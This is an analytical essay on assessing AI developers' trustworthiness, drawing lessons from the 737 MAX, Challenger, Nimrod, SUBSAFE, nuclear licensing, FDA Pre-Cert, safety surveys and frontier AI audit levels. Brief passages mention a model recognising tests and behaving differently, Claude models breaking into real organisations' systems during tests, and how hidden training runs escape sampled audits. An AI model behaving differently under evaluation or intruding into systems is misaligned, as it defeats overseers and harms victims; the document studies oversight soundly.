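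In its safety argument, Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But in a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, enough time for 2.7 degrees of movement, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this finding to the FAA or to airlines, and no rule required it to.

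The panel found no research to support the four-second figure. The figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to correct it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

Another number in the safety case had a similar weakness. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. It met this limit partly by assuming a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system's own failure probability only had to be about one in 10,000. The panel thought the guidance Boeing used for this assumption was meant for choosing flight tests. Someone reading only the final figure would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on the assumption.

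At least one of the delegated employees saw part of the danger. In 2016 he raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not make adequate design changes in response, and he did not tell the FAA about his concerns. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers doing certification work, and recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

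More candour from Boeing might not have been enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey of the FAA's safety organisation, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them.

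Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its tone is prosecutorial. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the FAA's rules. They may be largely right, although the international panel questioned compliance on several points. If they are, the rules allowed a manufacturer to withhold the test result that mattered most. An outside team could have exposed the problem by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and failing the sensor without warning. Boeing's assumptions about pilots reflect poorly on its competence, but its lack of candour was more serious, because it already had a warning from its own simulator.

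### Challenger

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. On 28 January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it.

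The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, tried to find out where the managers' figure came from. He pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He found a similar spread of opinion about the main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger's last flight.

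| Who made the estimate | Chance of main-engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

By 2011 the shuttle had flown 135 missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, which is about one in 68. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so this rate doesn't measure the risk in 1986, but it does show that one in 100 was a closer estimate than one in 100,000. If the risk had been one in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At one in 100, it would have been about 39 per cent.

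Managers had drawn confidence from the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last. But even if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, there was a 79 per cent chance that 24 flights in a row would succeed. Either group would have expected roughly this record, so it could not settle their disagreement.

Engineers had also seen warnings after some flights, when they found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings. The designers had never intended the rings to erode. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge's design has failed even though it is still standing, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will be.

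NASA also loosened its rules for the engines' turbine blades. Originally, sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the running time NASA wanted to certify. NASA then applied the rule to separate parts. Later it set a limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Finally it proposed to count only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA had an argument for each change, and each change helped it keep to its schedule.

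Feynman gave two possible explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to reassure the government to keep its funding, which would be a failure of candour. Or they may have believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The loosening of the rules was also a failure of constancy. The managers could easily have checked their estimate against the range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

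Yet Feynman thought the same agency handled the shuttle's flight software extremely well. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as a serious event. It had found only about six in the whole programme. NASA's leaders and budget pressures were the same for the software as for the boosters, so the agency's overall character can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the software had a group whose job was to prove the programmers wrong. Even so, managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because the software had worked for so long.

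### Nimrod XV230

Boeing's assurance rested on delegated approvals, and NASA's on confidence in past flights. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a written safety case, a document meant to prevent such misplaced trust. On 2 September 2006 one of these aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air duct that had been in the aircraft for decades.

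The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team had done the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who drew it up assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

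BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team didn't read them carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

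The finished file looked like evidence because it contained a list of hazards, an argument that the aircraft was safe and an independent adviser's approval. But the adviser, QinetiQ, had signed only on trust in BAE, and the ministry then relied on that signature, so the added review did not provide a check on BAE's work.

A real check would have taken little effort. Someone could have counted the open hazards in the reports in an afternoon. An inspection of the relevant bay would have shown that fuel pipes ran close to a duct at about 400 degrees, in a space without automatic fire suppression. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft best, but few had heard of the safety case, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. In November 2004, about four months before the safety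 case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but even that did not prompt anyone to look again.

All three organisations failed in competence, and BAE Systems also failed in candour. A lack of goodwill seems to have been less of a problem, at least at the ministry. People who wanted the crews to be safe still signed a document they had not checked. A coroner had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety", but Haddon-Cave rejected this and blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

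Most of the wreckage had disappeared, and BAE Systems said that the cause of the fire "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company still accepted full responsibility for failings in its own work on the safety review and apologised. The safety case was faulty whatever the exact source of the fuel, because its paperwork left hazards unresolved.

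Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also complained that audits tended to examine process rather than substance. An earlier inquiry into British railway safety had also heard that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

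### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has a stricter rule about what counts as evidence. Its submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, with 129 people aboard. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints with a new ultrasonic technique, on the understanding that this would not delay the submarine. They found that 14 per cent were below standard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, but it does not know the exact cause.

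Two months later the Navy set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for its technical requirements, told Congress after the loss of Columbia that the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence" (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). This means records made when the work was done and signed by the person responsible, such as weld forms, pressure-test results and approved exceptions to the rules. Without such records the Navy will not certify the boat, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

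The rule removes most of the need to trust the shipyard's character, but a worker could still sign a false form, so the Navy inspects a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records. Separate offices set the technical standards, manage cost and schedule, and carry out audits, so the manager under pressure to deliver a submarine on time can't relax a standard alone. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on the first trials, which gives them a strong personal reason to care whether the records are true.

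SUBSAFE covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE's narrow scope helps make it practical to demand evidence, since inspectors can list every component that matters.

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003. It lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

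The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should. Two of the earlier submarines sank in 1925 and 1927 after surface ships rammed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593) 3 August 1961*, and better weld records would not have prevented either loss. Submarine design and training also changed a great deal over the century. Sullivan, who was defending a programme he helped to run, said that whatever sank the Scorpion was probably outside SUBSAFE's scope. It is fair to make that allowance, but it should also apply to losses before 1963. Still, the loss of a submarine would be very hard to hide, and 40 years without losing a certified one is a good record even with these caveats.

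In the mid-1980s, after two decades in which the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine, audits and a senior review found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. NASA had drifted in much the same way, but the Navy was already looking for the problem before Challenger and found it without losing a submarine.

### What carries over to AI companies

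Boeing's delegated engineers had to judge a product their employer's fortunes depended on, as do employees of frontier AI developers. The Anthropic staff who changed their survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6 may have felt similar pressure. The aviation panel's remedy, a protected channel for contacting someone outside the company, would suit AI companies just as well.

QinetiQ's signature shows why a reader who learns that an independent organisation agreed with an AI risk report still needs to know what that organisation examined. This applies even to METR, which is a much better reviewer than QinetiQ was because it clearly reads what developers give it and has found errors. Haddon-Cave's advice that a system's operators, rather than its builder, should write its safety case is harder to apply to AI. A frontier developer usually both builds and runs its model, so its staff have the practical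 knowledge he valued but also the conflict of interest he feared.

"Objective quality evidence" could help outsiders check many of the claims that AI developers now ask them to accept. A company could keep signed records of whether its monitors were running, which training runs had put pressure on a model's chain of thought, and whether test machines had an internet connection. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, someone would have had to test the connection that Anthropic wrongly believed was closed and sign the result before the company's hacking tests began.

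Such records can show what a company did, but similar evidence of what a model is like is much harder to produce. Engineers know how water pressure rises with depth and how to test a joint against it, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a model's hidden aims. A joint also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, whereas a model might recognise a test and behave differently, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. METR had this concern about Opus 4.6.

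Feynman's criticism of the shuttle's main engines applies to AI models too. Engineers usually test the materials of a new engine, then its parts, and then the whole machine. NASA's contractor designed and assembled the shuttle engine all at once, which made faults hard to trace and expensive to correct. AI developers likewise train a model as a whole and look for faults afterwards, and they understand its parts much less well than engineers understand a turbine blade.

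Airlines also have an operating record that AI companies lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that over five years there had been only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That record gave regulators some reason to trust the certification process, but it was little evidence about new software on a new aircraft model. AI companies nearly always face this second problem, because they replace their models every few months and one version's good behaviour is limited evidence about a more capable successor. Even billions of uneventful conversations would be little evidence of how a model would behave in a rare situation where it could do great harm.

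The Navy changed SUBSAFE's safety criterion 37 times in the programme's first 11 years, even though it was working with a more stable technology than AI. Holden Karnofsky's objection that rigid rules suit a changing technology badly therefore does not rule out a similar programme for AI. NASA changed its rules too, and the important difference was who could approve a change. SUBSAFE gave that power to engineers who were not responsible for the schedule, while at frontier developers the chief executive usually has a large say in both rule changes and the schedule.

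Accidents in the older industries were also hard to miss. The first 737 MAX crash started an investigation within days, and after the second, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. But when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed. An AI company could therefore appear to have a clean safety record when it does not, without the company or the public knowing.

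## Whether a company's character can be assessed

Outsiders cannot yet inspect a model as thoroughly as a shipyard inspects a weld, so they might try to assess the developer instead. Regulators in other industries have done this for decades by investigating licence applicants, vetting managers and appraising companies' working habits. But psychologists have argued about whether character predicts conduct at all.

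### Character as a condition of a licence

Section 182a of the US Atomic Energy Act (*License applications* in the U.S. Code) lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demand the information it needs to judge "the character of the applicant". The Act doesn't fully define character, so the NRC had to work out its meaning case by case.

In the late 1970s Houston Lighting & Power was building the South Texas Project's two reactors. Over about six years, NRC staff carried out more than 70 inspections and investigations, and issued more than 40 notices that the project had broken a rule or a voluntary commitment. A special investigation in 1979–80 found 22 violations and confirmed that people had harassed and intimidated quality inspectors. The NRC proposed a $100,000 penalty and told a licensing board to decide early whether the company's character and competence ruled out a licence.

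The board examined the company's record of compliance, its response when inspectors found violations, and its candour with regulators and other parties. A citizens' group also wanted it to assess foresight, judgement, perception, resolve, integrity and values. The board thought these too abstract to help, and an appeal board agreed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Houston Lighting & Power Company, et al* (1985). Only traits connected with building or running a reactor counted. O'Neill similarly recommends judging trustworthiness in the matter at hand.

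The NRC had also named two failings that could each justify refusing a licence. One was "abdication of responsibility", or leaving too much to a contractor, and the other was "abdication of knowledge", or failing to keep informed about the work. It would be useful to ask AI developers about both. In 2026 Anthropic wrongly believed that a contractor's test machines were offline, and OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know what their colleagues had seen weeks earlier.

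The citizens' group argued that Houston Lighting & Power's past conduct should decide whether it got a licence. The appeal board replied that a licensing decision is a prediction, so the company's corrections count too. The company had accepted most of the findings, paid the penalty and replaced its main contractor, Brown & Root. The licensing board made an exception for intentional lack of candour, which might justify refusal whatever the company did afterwards. This seems right, because regulators rely on an applicant's candour when they assess its claims to have reformed.

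According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission papers, the company's candour became an issue in the second phase of the case, when the citizens' group accused it of being slow to disclose a consultant's report on Brown & Root's engineering. The board still found the company's character and competence adequate and authorised both licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Houston Lighting and Power Company, et al* (1986) affirmed that decision.

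Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a harder case. After the accident at Unit 2 in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the undamaged Unit 1 to stay shut. Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others over falsified leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. Some reactor operators also cheated in licensing exams after the accident. In *Supplement 5 to the Safety Evaluation Report (SER) on TMI-1 Restart*, NRC staff reviewed nine investigations and concluded that they would probably have found the company did not meet the standard if they had known of the whole pattern earlier.

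In *Metropolitan Edison Company* (1985), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still allowed Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to restart. The commissioners described character as candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They approved the operator mainly because the plant's management had changed. A new company, GPU Nuclear, now ran the plant, and eight of its twelve senior employees had joined the group after the accident. The commissioners found no persuasive evidence of wrongdoing by anyone in charge.

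Commissioner James Asselstine dissented because he thought the new organisation was behaving like the old one. A contractor had broken safety procedures while cleaning up Unit 2, and the Department of Labor had upheld a discrimination complaint from an engineer who objected. Asselstine accused his colleagues of treating each failing separately and reassigning the people responsible, without asking why failings kept happening. He wanted NRC inspectors at the plant day and night for at least a year, and power limited to 25 per cent for at least six months.

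The NRC had held more than 155 days of hearings and examined this utility's management more extensively than any other's in its history, but its commissioners still disagreed about the company's character. Unit 1 then ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That only slightly supports the majority's view, because most reactors never have one. Asselstine's proposed safeguards would have helped whichever side was right.

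The regulator found serious failings in both cases and eventually approved both operators, but the character test still had consequences. Houston Lighting & Power changed its contractor and GPU changed its leadership while their cases were pending, and Unit 1 earned nothing for more than six years. The regulator probably did more good by pressing the companies to make these changes than by predicting how they would behave.

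British financial regulators apply a similar test to individuals. Before senior managers at banks take up their posts, regulators must approve them as "fit and proper". The Financial Conduct Authority considers honesty, integrity and reputation, then competence, then financial soundness. Employers must collect references covering six years and reassess their managers' fitness at least once a year. Assessing individuals avoids the question of what a company's character is, and the references make it harder for a manager with a bad record to start afresh elsewhere.

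The British test still depends on what regulators can find out. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower, but let him stay in his post. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior roles for approving a letter to the regulator that inaccurately described his relationship with the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Staley denied acting without integrity, but a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The FCA could check the letter against emails from Staley's former employer, JPMorgan, which were better evidence than it had obtained from years of vetting.

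### Certifying the maker instead of the product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to go further and let an appraisal of a company replace part of the review of its products. In 2017 it launched a pilot called Pre-Cert for medical software, such as apps that diagnose or treat disease. Makers update this software often, and reviewing each version was slow under a law designed for physical devices. Regulators face the same difficulty with AI developers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

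Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because federal law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. It looked for five kinds of excellence: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture".

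FDA staff interviewed engineers, clinicians and managers, and identified 250 possible measures of performance, such as complaints, defects and the number of updates a company had to withdraw. According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), they learned more from data showing that a company's processes worked over time than from its written procedures. They then tested whether an appraisal of the company could replace some of the usual paperwork on a product. Reviewers could work with a full report, or with a bare statement that the company was certified if they weren't expected to look further, but short summaries raised more questions than they answered.

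The pilot ended in September 2022 because the FDA could not run the programme under existing law. It could not make companies supply more information than the statute already required. It also had to use a legal route meant for new types of device, and few of the companies' products qualified. Any special conditions it set through that route would have applied to similar products from other makers, including ones it had never appraised. The FDA therefore asked Congress for new powers.

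New powers would not have solved every problem, because the FDA had not set its criteria in advance and its early appraisals were therefore too vague to support decisions. The FDA also concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for riskier and newer devices. A good development process makes a good product more likely, but somebody still has to check the product, as the delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX had shown. Most frontier AI models would be new and potentially high-risk, and the FDA thought appraising the company was least adequate on its own for devices of that kind.

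### Whether character predicts conduct

These assessments assume that a company or manager who has behaved well will continue to do so. The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 paper, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued that people greatly overestimate how consistently even individuals behave. Their view, called situationism, is that small features of a situation often predict conduct better than traits such as honesty or compassion do.

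One of their main examples is an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk, either about jobs for seminary graduates or about the parable of the Good Samaritan. The experimenters told some students that they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

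| How much of a hurry the student was in | Share who offered help |
|---|---|
| Little | 63 per cent |
| Moderate | 45 per cent |
| Great | 10 per cent |

The students' answers to a questionnaire about their religious outlook did not predict who would stop to help. The topic of the talk had no statistically significant effect either, although 53 per cent of those preparing to discuss the Good Samaritan helped, against 29 per cent of the others. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald replied in 1975 that, with so few students, these figures were quite compatible with the parable having had a real effect.

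There were only 40 students, and the percentages imply that only eight were in little hurry. Darley and Batson also observed each student once, so they could not tell whether the students who helped would also have been the more helpful ones on other days. Situationists also often cite a 1972 study in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. When other researchers repeated the study two years later, they found no such effect.

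Psychologists who defend the concept of traits reply that a trait is a tendency that shows over many occasions. Seymour Epstein reported in 1979 that people's behaviour on one day poorly predicted their behaviour on another, but that averages over many days were much more stable. If any two of a person's acts correlate at 0.3, for example, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average of ten acts will correlate with the average of ten others at (10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81.

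This is a good reply to the claim that traits do not exist, but it is less helpful for predicting one important decision. On the same assumptions, the average of ten past acts correlates with a single new act at only about 0.49. Even an endless record could not raise the correlation above 0.55, the square root of 0.3. A long record might therefore be a good guide to how often a developer will report minor faults, but a poor guide to whether it will hold back a dangerous model when a rival is about to release something similar.

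Doris allows that people are consistent within narrow kinds of situation. Someone may be reliably brave at sea but timid in an argument. Organisations seem to be similar. Feynman found that, at the time of the Challenger accident, NASA tested its flight software rigorously but deceived itself about the boosters. An assessor would probably do better to ask how a developer handles failed tests or warnings from junior staff than whether it is a responsible company.

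Organisations also differ from individuals because their members change. The NRC saw new managers as a reason to trust GPU Nuclear, but good people can leave too. Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt seven months after the FDA's report and sold off its products, and patients could have learned little about the new owners from an appraisal of Pear's culture. Rules, budgets and habits can also outlast the staff, as Asselstine feared at Three Mile Island, so replacing managers does not necessarily remove the causes of their bad behaviour.

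A company also creates many of the situations in which its employees act. The 1973 experiment may overstate how much hurry affects seminarians, but managers decide how rushed their engineers are. OpenAI's executives reportedly did so when they put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring. Outsiders can learn about deadlines, bonuses and who can stop a test more easily than they can measure anyone's virtue.

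### Costly signals

Companies can also try to prove their character with a costly signal, which is a sacrifice too great for a company without that character to copy. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees.

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one would each gain $100 million in sales if customers believed they were careful. Opening its incident records to an auditor would cost the careful developer $20 million in staff time. It would cost the careless one $150 million, because the auditor would find problems it would have to fix. Only the careful developer would profit from opening its records, so customers could treat that as evidence of care. A $50 million donation to safety research would not be evidence of care, because either developer would pay $50 million to gain $100 million.

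Turning down a contract is a less clear signal, because a principled company and an opportunist lose the same revenue. Unlike the opportunist, the principled company values keeping its product out of a use it objects to. An opportunist would refuse the contract only if it expected the reputational gain to be worth more than the lost business. To judge a refusal, outsiders therefore have to compare what the company expected to lose with what it expected to gain.

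### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for the department, permitting offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These facts were undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

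Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

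The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The estimate came from a company seeking relief, and the judges who refused to suspend one of the designations called the financial risk "relatively contained". But Hegseth had spelled out the main penalties before Anthropic decided, so the company must have known that refusing could be expensive, though it may have hoped that he was bluffing or that the courts would protect it.

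The company may also have gained a good deal. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed or joined briefs supporting it. Frontier developers compete fiercely for staff, so support from rivals' employees could help it recruit. Giving in might also have hurt the company, if employees who had joined for its principles had left. An unprincipled company with the same workforce and customers might therefore have refused as well. But refusing would have been a very large risk for such a company, so the episode is still fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will accept serious losses to keep these two restrictions.

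Anthropic's refusal of the department's demand is weaker evidence about its other promises. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause. It had reasons for treating the two commitments differently, but anyone who had predicted from its firmness on one that it would keep the other would have been wrong. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the department but could keep building better models, whereas a pause would have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

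Anthropic also could not have made sure that the restrictions worked, because they existed only in the contract and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The dispute also raised a question about its candour. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic itself submitted media reports to the court that said it had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

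Such a refusal shows that a company holds to its own values, but other people may not share them. A developer that cared just as much about the public could have signed because it believed that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. The department treated Anthropic's stance as a reason for distrust. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The California judge found that the department's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company, and set aside one designation as illegal retaliation.

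Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had made a second designation under a different statute. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law concerned what the company did to Claude, not its motives. The dissenting judge thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. None of these judges concluded that the company was insincere. The department objected to having a supplier that sincerely put its own limits first.

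### What safety-culture surveys can measure

Signals like this one come mostly from a company's leaders. Employees see far more of the company's daily conduct, and industries such as nuclear power survey their own workers about safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that affect how people deal with danger. The surveys typically cover whether managers act on reported hazards, whether staff feel free to stop unsafe work, and whether deadlines override procedures.

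Workers' answers to safety surveys do give some information about a company's safety. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar found that workers' answers in 20 Israeli factories agreed fairly well with safety inspectors' opinions of the same factories. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues reported in 2014 that survey scores at American nuclear plants were related to several measures of the plants' safety performance at the time, but they found weaker evidence that the scores predicted later performance.

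But a poor safety-climate score may result from past accidents as well as predict future ones. Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many earlier studies in 2010 and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted injuries. This is a particular problem for AI, where people most want to prevent kinds of accidents that have not yet happened.

Employees may also give the answers their employer wants, a risk METR raised about Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. An outside body that surveyed the whole staff anonymously would get franker answers, and could compare safety teams with product teams or one year with the next. If the share of testers who felt able to halt a test fell by half before a major release, a board or regulator would have good reason to investigate.

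Surveys are therefore best at detecting whether staff can report bad news to their superiors, but they cannot detect dangers that staff have not noticed. The people who approved the Nimrod's safety case sincerely believed the aircraft was safe, and a survey would have recorded their confidence.

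## What outside evaluations and audits can verify

An outside evaluator can look for dangers that a company's staff have missed, and an auditor can check whether the staff's account of their own work is true. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those organisations looked at areas such as deception, hacking and the model's ability to work independently for long periods. Audits of AI companies themselves are newer, and what they can establish depends mostly on what the company lets the auditor see.

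### Four levels of audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits by how little the auditor takes on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of testing one system to permanent inspection of a whole company. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and companies, so the proposal comes partly from people who might conduct such audits.

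A useful claim to follow through the levels is that a company has done no large training runs it hasn't disclosed. The claim matters because outsiders can't test a model they don't know about, and they can't learn anything about it from the company's released models.

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions of one system through the developer's servers, reads the model's chain of thought, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company also supplies a few internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model. This access lets the auditor find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. She can't find abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, or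 deliberate concealment. She can only repeat what the company told her about the training-run claim. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. Evaluators had already done work of this kind by January 2026.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She has partial access to the models' inner workings, and sees samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and files on decisions and past incidents. She reruns some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers are using. She can catch careless work, rules that staff ignore, and a company that reports only its best results. But she assumes that her samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her. Brundage and colleagues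 thought such an audit might cost $1 million or more and become feasible by mid-2026.

Detecting a hidden training run depends on those two assumptions. Suppose a company disguised the run as 20 ordinary jobs in its records, and an auditor examined 5 per cent of all jobs at random. She would have about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰), and would then have to recognise it as part of a hidden run. If the company had left the run out of its records, she would have no chance of finding it, however many jobs she examined. Brundage and colleagues accordingly list undisclosed training runs among the things that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect.

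An AAL-3 audit lasts for years. The auditor has full access to the models, their training data and internal messages about safety. She can examine any decision, and can review major ones while the company is making them. Someone other than the company pays her. An oversight body receives her unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

An auditor could test a company's claim about its training runs by compute accounting, which means checking whether the company's disclosed work accounts for all its computing power. If a company runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, it uses 3 million chip-days. If its known work accounts for 2.9 million of them, the auditor can rule out a hidden run of more than 100,000 chip-days, but not a smaller one. She also has to know about every chip, including any the company rents elsewhere. And she still has to assume that the monitoring works as intended, that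 nobody tampered with the chips before they arrived, and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

AAL-4 removes most of these assumptions as well. Several independent teams make unannounced visits and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Cryptographic records show whether anyone has altered the logs, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. These checks should expose even a fairly small secret run, unless the company has found a way to cheat that nobody foresaw or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

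"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It judged AAL-3 at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, though heavy investment might make them ready by early and late 2027 respectively. It estimates that either of these higher levels would cost several million dollars a year, which is little for a frontier developer, so the main obstacles are probably technical and organisational. Even if every leading developer reached AAL-2, the public would still have only the developers' word that they were not training models in secret.

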